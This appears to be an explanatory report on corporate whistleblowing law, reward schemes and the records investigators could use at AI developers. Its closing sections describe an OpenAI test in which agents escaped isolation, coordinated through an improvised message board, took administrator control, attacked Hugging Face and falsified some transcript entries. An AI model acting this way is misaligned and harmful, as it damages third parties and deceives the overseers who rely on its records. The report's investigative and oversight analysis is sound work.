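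They summarised the results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The figures below compare companies whose use differs by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies vary. If use follows a bell curve, this is about the gap between a company with average use and one whose use is higher than that of five-sixths of companies.

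| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total value of settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

On these figures, a company that would otherwise pay $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $2 million less. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that companies with more active channels were reported to regulators more often. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives slightly different one-year figures from the study, 3.8% and 9.1%.

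Nobody assigned companies at random to have many or few reports, so the study cannot show that the reports caused the difference. If ten well-run companies had 60 reports and 5 lawsuits each, and ten badly run ones had 20 reports and 10 lawsuits each, the companies with three times the reports would have half the lawsuits, even if no report ever prevented one. Among the real companies, those with rapid growth, weaker governance, weaker internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings did use their reporting systems less, as Stubben and Welch acknowledge in a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as size and profit, but hardly for whether managers are honest.

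Another bias works in the opposite direction. Serious trouble at a company should produce more internal reports and more lawsuits, which would make active channels look harmful. Stubben and Welch found that more internal reports went with fewer lawsuits, so any real benefit might be larger than their figures suggest. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but the study gives directors good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news in itself.

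Lawsuits and settlements measure a company's legal costs, not the harm it does, so they are less useful to outsiders than to directors. Those costs would fall if managers used internal reports to fix problems early, but also if they used the reports to prepare a better defence or to settle with a critic before anyone sued.

### Should staff report internally first?

A senior executive could help the engineer faster than anyone outside the company, by delaying the release that afternoon. A regulator would first have to understand the test, request the log and perhaps argue with the company's lawyers. Colleagues can also spot a false alarm, such as a test run with the wrong settings, before it damages anyone's reputation.

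Companies have their own reasons to prefer internal reports. *Using Effective Internal Reporting to Understand and Mitigate Corporate Risk* (Corporate Counsel, 2025), an article by a law firm, argues that most employees will report internally "rather than to the government" if the programme is credible. It recommends that companies encourage reports, investigate them efficiently and forbid retaliation. These steps would help the engineer. But the article also lists preventing external whistleblowers as a benefit, which is not always in the public's interest.

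When an employee reports a problem internally, the company learns who is raising it, how much that person knows and which documents could prove it. The company's lawyers can then interview witnesses before any official does, and may be able to keep their notes privileged. Much of this is ordinary legal work, and a company is entitled to defend itself, but it may prepare its defence without fixing the problem, as Enron did. An employee who is fired for reporting may receive compensation under anti-retaliation law, but usually long after the product in question has gone on sale.

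Once an engineer's written complaint has a date and a case number, managers cannot credibly claim that nobody warned them. A court may also decide that they should have expected a lawsuit and stopped deleting records from that day. Dinesh Thakur's internal review at Ranbaxy, for instance, showed what the leadership had known.

Whether an internal report helps depends largely on who approved the release. If a middle manager approved it without telling anyone senior, executives will probably want to know, and the internal channel is likely to be the fastest remedy. If the chief executive approved it after reading the test results, the same report mostly gives the company a warning. The engineer often cannot tell which is true. A rule that forced staff to report internally first would work best for ordinary mistakes, but it is least needed there because employees already tend to take those to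 their managers. It would do the most harm when the leadership is at fault.

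## Legal protection and rewards for reports to outsiders

If the engineer reports the failed test to an authority outside the company, the company may find out and fire the engineer. US law does little to prevent this. It mostly lets the employee claim compensation afterwards, and in a few fields it offers a reward large enough to make the risk worth taking.

### How a retaliation claim works

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most AI safety warnings fall outside them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers financial fraud, and AIR21, a statute from 2000, covers aviation safety. Claims under the two laws work in much the same way because Sarbanes-Oxley uses AIR21's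 rules of proof.

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates both kinds of complaint. The text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and their subsidiaries and contractors. It would usually not cover an AI developer owned entirely by private investors, unless the developer worked as a contractor for a listed company.

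Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of another federal law on shareholder fraud, even if they are wrong. They must report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Newspapers are not among these recipients, and a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the act did not protect Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, two auditors Boeing fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls.

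The engineer could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley only by connecting the failed test to something the company told investors, for instance that the model had passed.

AIR21 gives broader protection, but only in aviation. According to OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, it covers companies with federal certificates to design or build aircraft or to run an airline, and their contractors and suppliers. It protects employees who report, or are about to report, a violation or alleged violation of an FAA rule or standard to their employer or the federal government. A Boeing mechanic who reports a missing removal record does not have to show that the missing record deceived anyone. The act does not protect employees who deliberately break a safety rule on their own initiative.

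The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. That standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

Suppose the AI company were subject to such a law and dismissed the engineer three weeks after the report, citing costs. The engineer could point to the timing, a recent good review and a manager's angry message. The company could win by producing a list of planned redundancies, dated before the report, with the engineer's name on it. Both sides would rely on records made at the time, and the company would hold nearly all of them.

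An employee has only 90 days to complain under AIR21 and 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, the employee can start the case again in federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot force the dispute into private arbitration.

Employees who win can get their jobs back, with back pay and legal costs. Under AIR21, an early order to reinstate an employee takes effect even while the company contests it. These remedies aim to restore what the employee lost, so a company determined to remove a whistleblower risks little more than the wages it would have paid anyway, plus the legal bills.

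### What happened to Trevor Murray

Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required them to be independent of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, according to the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) reports that the supervisor had recently given him a strong review. UBS said it was cutting thousands of jobs to save money.

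Murray won $903,300 at trial in 2017, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not been asked whether UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that an employee must show that the employer treated them worse because of the report, but not that anyone bore them ill will. The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if that employee had not made a report.

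That ruling made claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, by two votes to one, over a different phrase in the judge's instructions to the jury. The judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report has affected how the dismissal came about, but may have played no part in the decision.

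In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray argued that eight other appeals courts used the broader definition. The Second Circuit had said that none of the cases he cited considered whether that wording was suitable for a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). Murray lost the award and a further $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). Nearly 14 years after his dismissal, and despite earlier wins before a jury and the Supreme Court, he would have to win again for UBS to owe him anything.

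### Why it matters who hears first

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives better terms to people who report securities violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) lists direct access to federal court, a longer deadline for suing and double back pay. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* gives the deadline as six years.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 | Dodd-Frank |
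|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The employer or the federal government | The SEC |
| Time to bring a claim | 180 days | 90 days | Six years |
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Labor Department | Federal court |
| Back pay | Once, with interest | Once | Double, with interest |

The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had neither told the SEC nor used the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure within its 180-day limit, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2018 that he could not, because that act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

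The decision puts employees at a disadvantage if they report only internally, as most companies ask them to. Somers would have had six years to sue and the prospect of double back pay if he had also written to the SEC before his dismissal. A careful lawyer would now tell a client to write to the SEC before reporting internally, or at least on the same day.

### How often employees win

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, examined every Labor Department decision on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims from the act's first three years, more than 700 in all. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that the department had received 1,273 complaints since 2002, ruled for the employee in 17 and dismissed 841. Employees therefore won about 2% of those 858 cases.

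Many of the claims may have been weak, and the count leaves out settlements, which often go to the people with the best evidence. But Moberly read the decisions and found that officials interpreted the act narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Many employees lost on legal points, such as a missed deadline or an employer the act didn't cover, before anyone decided whether the company had punished them. Congress fixed some of this in 2010 by extending the deadline from 90 days to 180 and giving employees the right to a jury trial.

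### Secrecy agreements and Rule 21F-17

Companies can discourage reports by having staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal the company's information, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. US courts will generally not enforce such a contract against someone who reports a crime to the authorities. However, Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that found broad agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

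Even an employee who has taken legal advice may hesitate. Suppose an engineer owns company shares worth $2 million and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will find a way to cancel them if the engineer speaks out. The expected loss is $100,000, before legal fees, and the engineer gains nothing personally by speaking. OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing staff in roughly this position. A company can deter staff this way without suing anyone, and if it never sues, no judge gets the chance to strike out the clause.

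SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under Dodd-Frank, forbids "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). A company can break the rule without intending to silence anyone, as Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC’s Whistleblower Rule?* points out. The SEC can therefore penalise a company for the wording of its contracts before any employee has tried to report a violation.

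In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one KBR had stopped from coming forward. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblower's law firm. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower reward.

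Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. After seven more companies settled, Bishop asked whether the SEC had gone beyond its powers in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* Rule 21F-17(a) protects only contact with the SEC about securities law, so an AI company could fully comply with it and still forbid staff to discuss a dangerous model with any other agency.

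### The European approach

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields that include financial services, product safety, transport, the environment, public health and data protection. It covers contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2021, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany.

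An employee in Murray's position would have an easier case under the directive. Once employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its actions. Murray had to prove the connection between his report and the harm himself. Somers would have fared better too, because the directive protects internal and external reports equally and lets people choose where to report first.

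The directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Public authorities must also reply within set periods. Someone who goes to the press is still protected if they reported to an authority first and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

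But the directive does not require governments to pay whistleblowers, and it may not protect the engineer if the reported danger breaks no EU rule.

### How rewards work

A successful retaliation claim at best puts employees back where they were, while a reward can leave them better off. The SEC must pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the award must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

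Suppose a tip leads the SEC to fine a company $15 million, and the company pays $12 million before it runs out of money. The award must be between 10% and 30% of the amount paid, or $1.2 million to $3.6 million. The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if it expects the award to stay below $5 million, so it would normally pay $3.6 million. If the whistleblower waited two years to report without good reason, the SEC might pay 15%, or $1.8 million. Two colleagues who reported together would share one award. If the company paid nothing, the whistleblower would get nothing, as happened in 2025 to one who had explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses.

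Award money comes from a fund of penalties paid by lawbreakers, so awards do not reduce what victims receive. The fund held about $319 million in September 2025.

The SEC's total whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. They came to $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) reported that the SEC made no awards in the first three months of fiscal 2026. By August the agency had awarded more than $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. Awards for the full year were more than double those of 2025 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar scheme for derivatives markets, granted 15 awards totaling over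 $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*).

Since rewards are a share of sanctions, they depend on how actively the agency enforces the law. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 SEC enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, both down again from the year before. Rewards come several years after cases, so the decline may affect people who report now more than those the SEC has just paid.

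Small fines have the same effect. If a law capped the fine at $1 million, a 30% award would be at most $300,000, and an engineer at a frontier developer might own shares worth several times that. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers unless the sanctions are large. They add that the reward must stay below the sanction. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit.

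### What the evidence shows

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the companies didn't disclose themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Dyck and colleagues also found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health-care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can often use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep between 15% and 30% of what is recovered. Dinesh Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy, received about $48 million under the law. The difference between industries fits the idea that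 rewards encourage people to report fraud, but health care differs in many other ways, and its staff may see more of what goes wrong.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, came closer to isolating the effect of money. It used appeals-court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country but not in others. Where the expected gain rose, people filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more of the cases ended in a settlement.

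Rewards may also deter fraud that nobody would otherwise have reported. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced a similar threat before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. The act changed less for these companies, so they served as the comparison group. Companies newly exposed to the threat became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud, relative to that group. The estimate is less certain than that range implies, because researchers can observe only signs of fraud and the cases that someone catches. It is still some of the best evidence that a reward scheme changes what companies do.

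Reporting still often harms the whistleblower. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important duties. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases across 15 industries and found that whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43% to 57% of them and helped it in 17% to 30%. At least 13% of the whistleblowers received death threats. Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each one. Both samples probably leave out people who lost their jobs over a tip that led nowhere.

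Beri and Baker found a financial motive in only 27% of their cases, but just four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. The finding therefore does not show that rewards are unimportant.

### Do rewards attract weak claims or bypass the company?

Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, has argued that its whistleblower award programme creates "perverse incentives", Jacobin reported. One worry is that the prospect of millions of dollars will attract many worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year. It made awards to 48 people and turned down claims from 275.

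Much of the SEC's tip volume came from two people, who sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 of the roughly 24,980 received the year before. Without their tips, the earlier figure of around 500 for each member of the sifting team falls to about 220. The SEC can ban people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five claimants in 2025.

The SEC pays for a tip only when the information leads to a successful case, so a worthless tip earns its sender nothing. It still takes up staff time, and it would do more serious damage if it led to an undeserved penalty. Beri and Baker argue that this is the main risk, since companies that expected fines whether or not they obeyed the law would have less reason to obey it. The findings of Dey and colleagues are reassuring, because the Justice Department joined a larger share of the lawsuits when incentives were stronger.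 A smaller share would be expected if the stronger incentives had mainly attracted bad claims.

Companies also worry that employees will take problems to the SEC for money instead of reporting them internally, when the company could have fixed them early. But the Congressional Research Service cites SEC data showing that about 80% of those who received awards in 2016 had first reported internally. The SEC may raise the award percentage for people who use internal channels, and it did not reduce any award in 2025 for interfering with an internal channel. Its rules also treat the date of an internal report as the date of the report to the SEC, provided the person goes to the SEC within 120 days.

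The 80% figure describes successful claimants, who may be unusually conscientious, and it predates the Supreme Court's decision in Somers's case. An employee who waits 120 days now keeps a claim to the reward but has no Dodd-Frank protection from dismissal in the meantime. If more people start to skip the internal channel, this gap in protection may be as much a cause as the reward.

### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

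None of this helps if the agency does not understand what it receives. Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to match the steady returns of Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York money manager. Markopolos tried to reproduce Madoff's stated strategy and concluded that it was impossible, in part because it would have required more stock-index options than existed on the exchange. He had no access to Madoff's files and worked from marketing documents, public market data and arithmetic.

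He wrote to the SEC's Boston office in 2000 and again in 2001. In 2005 he sent the SEC's New York staff a paper titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. He wrote that Madoff was highly likely to be running a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid with later investors' money. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

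The SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the failure in August 2009. The agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them competent. The report found no record that the Boston office had passed on the first letter from Markopolos, and the New York office took one day to decide not to pursue the second. The staff who handled his 2005 paper discounted it partly because Markopolos was neither Madoff's employee nor an investor. They concentrated on lesser questions, such as whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, and when Madoff gave contradictory answers, they tended to accept them.

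Markopolos may also have wanted a reward. His is the one case in Beri and Baker's sample where money could have been the only motive, although the SEC could then pay only for tips about insider trading. His motive did not affect whether his arithmetic was correct, which anyone with the right training could have checked.

The staff could have settled the matter with one request to the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that keeps its own record of the shares each firm holds. In January 2005, the statements for one client fund showed about $2.5 billion in large-company shares, while the clearing house held less than $18 million of such shares for Madoff's entire firm. Madoff gave investigators his clearing house account number when he testified in May 2006. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the clearing house the following Monday and catch him.

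## What AI companies record and what investigators could use

Most of what an outsider might want to check about a frontier model is on computers that its developer controls. Frontier developers have no equivalent of the clearing house whose records could have exposed Madoff, so investigators need to know which records the company creates and what each can prove.

### The main kinds of record

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
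|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The data, settings and computing power that went into a model, and when its behaviour changed | Why staff chose those settings |
| Saved model versions | What the model could do at that stage, if someone runs it again | What it did on a particular day |
| Evaluation results | Which tests staff ran and how the model scored | Tests that nobody ran, and runs that staff discarded |
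| Agent transcripts | The inputs, outputs, actions and any recorded reasoning in one run | Anything the logging software missed |
| Monitoring alerts | When the company first had a warning, and who dealt with it | Behaviour the monitor was not designed to catch |
| Release decisions | Who approved a launch, and on what evidence | Pressure that nobody wrote down |
| Board minutes | What directors heard and decided | Most of the discussion, since minutes are usually short |
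| Staff messages | What people knew and thought at the time | Phone calls, and the context of a joke |

Someone investigating the engineer's failed test would want several of these records. The evaluation result gives the score, and the transcript shows what the model wrote. The record of the release decision shows whether the person who approved the launch had seen either. If the test is missing from that record, staff messages may show whether someone left it out on purpose.

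Saved model versions have no real equivalent in the older cases. An investigator with the right version of a model can repeat the test, whereas nobody can rerun a 2016 meeting at Boeing. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes and costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, although protecting it from thieves costs more. Besides the saved version, the investigator needs the original instructions, tools and settings, and has to repeat the test many times because a model's answers vary. If the model gives the dangerous answer in one run out of 50, the investigator needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

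To learn why people made the decisions they did, investigators need the last three kinds of record in the table. Most of what the public has seen of these records from frontier developers comes from lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The memos behind Sam Altman's removal

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days it agreed to bring him back. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had given the board's independent members a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

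In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says under oath that the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he got most or all of them from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

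Sutskever thus chose a format designed to leave no copy of a major internal complaint, but the memo survived. So did a second memo, which criticised OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever testified that his lawyers had a copy of the second memo, but his counsel told him not to answer questions about who else had one. MLex (2025) reported that a judge then upheld an order that he produce it. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* cites a New Yorker investigation that describes about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, a total that may cover both memos.

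The 52-page memo was contemporaneous, but much of it was second-hand. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the DSB, the board that reviewed new models for safety before release. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A dated entry in the board's files could have settled whether the review took place, unlike a screenshot of two people discussing it. Screenshots also leave out the surrounding messages, so an investigator should ask for the original conversation from the company's server.

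### What OpenAI published of the law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long, which said WilmerHale had found that the old board acted within its powers but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

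Outsiders cannot check these conclusions against the evidence. OpenAI said that WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times, but did not mention a written report. Readers would need to check, for example, the distinction between trust and safety. If a chief executive had misled colleagues about a safety review, as Sutskever's memo alleged, one lawyer might classify that as a trust issue and another as a safety issue. The summary does not discuss the allegation.

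The review had limited value in court too. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, argued that it had selectively disclosed privileged material about the review. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers. It barred them from telling the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation that OpenAI relied on, because the other side would then have needed a "mini-trial" on the investigation. A regulator could likewise give little weight to a review it cannot examine.

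### Musk's lawsuit and Greg Brockman's journal

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then he owned a competing AI company.

Musk's evidence included 2017 entries from Brockman's personal journal, in which Brockman weighed whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company. Private journals are among the most candid kinds of record because the writer expects no readers, but people also use them to try out ideas they later reject. OpenAI said that Musk had quoted the entries out of context.

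No court has ruled on whether the journal or Sutskever's memo proved anything, because Musk's suit against OpenAI was found to be too late. Jurors reached that finding in less than two hours after three weeks of testimony in spring 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict.

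Other people still obtained both because of the case. In March 2026, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give Brockman's journal to authors and news organisations that were suing it over copyright. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reported that, two months later, OpenAI also had to give them testimony from three executives in Musk's case.

Lawsuits like this are an unreliable way to oversee safety. They require a plaintiff with money and a personal claim, and the claim determines which records matter. Musk's claim concerned charitable donations. His expert on AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. The judge excluded as hearsay social media posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he left. Musk could probably have used the same words against the company if the executive had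 written them about his work while still employed there.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The copyright case in New York produced a much larger dispute over records. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. To show how often this happened, the newspaper and other publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users. But OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them.

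In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers suing OpenAI suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be more likely to delete their chats, in which case the surviving logs would understate how often this happened. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. Users had deleted conversations about their health, marriages and legal troubles, believing they would be gone. A district judge upheld the order in June. That September OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

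Later rulings relied on samples with identifying details removed, the first containing 20 million chats. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She also found that the witness OpenAI chose to speak for it was not properly prepared and had frustrated the questioning. Outsiders who obtain logs like these still need someone who can explain how the company created them.

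Sampling works well for measuring how often something happens. If one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. But a sample is nearly useless for finding one particular conversation, such as one where a model helped a user plan an attack. For that, a company has to either keep all chats for a time or flag dangerous ones as they occur and keep those for longer. Flagging is much easier to reconcile with users' privacy, but it depends on the company's monitor detecting the dangerous chats.

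### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had recorded several warnings before its most serious known incident, and staff had read some of them. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

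In its technical report, OpenAI describes three alerts. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal software store as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and preserved its storage. The company resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. A third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the tests, but the attack on Hugging Face had already ended on 13 July. An internal team had also noticed an agent using a message board in May.

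OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The June responders had already identified it, so the information was in the company's files more than a week before the attack began, but it had not reached the people who could have acted on it. Enron and Boeing had similar failures, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there was trying to hide the problem.

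OpenAI discovered its own role in the Hugging Face break-in by comparing records with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI first contacted it as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had separately found the name of an OpenAI server. Without Hugging Face's records, the connection would probably have taken longer to establish.

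The response also shows why a company should copy evidence before it repairs anything. On 20 July OpenAI's staff disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and started to rebuild the compromised systems. These security measures were sensible, but such measures change or remove evidence that an investigator would want to see. OpenAI copied the main message board the same day, and outside researchers later relied on that copy.

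### Six days with the agents' transcripts

OpenAI let three researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They visited OpenAI's premises three times, for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

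On their first visit, at the end of July, they had only about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million board entries. They told OpenAI that they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The company had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, but they contained only a minority of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts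 covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, like a mail server and an agent's own log. With the transcripts alone, the researchers might not have realised that most of what happened was missing. The fuller set also showed that they had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board. They had taken it for a stage of some project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

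About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, and a hash chain would not have revealed the falsification. Wijk and colleagues noticed only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy of the message board, although by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained control of the system that stored it.

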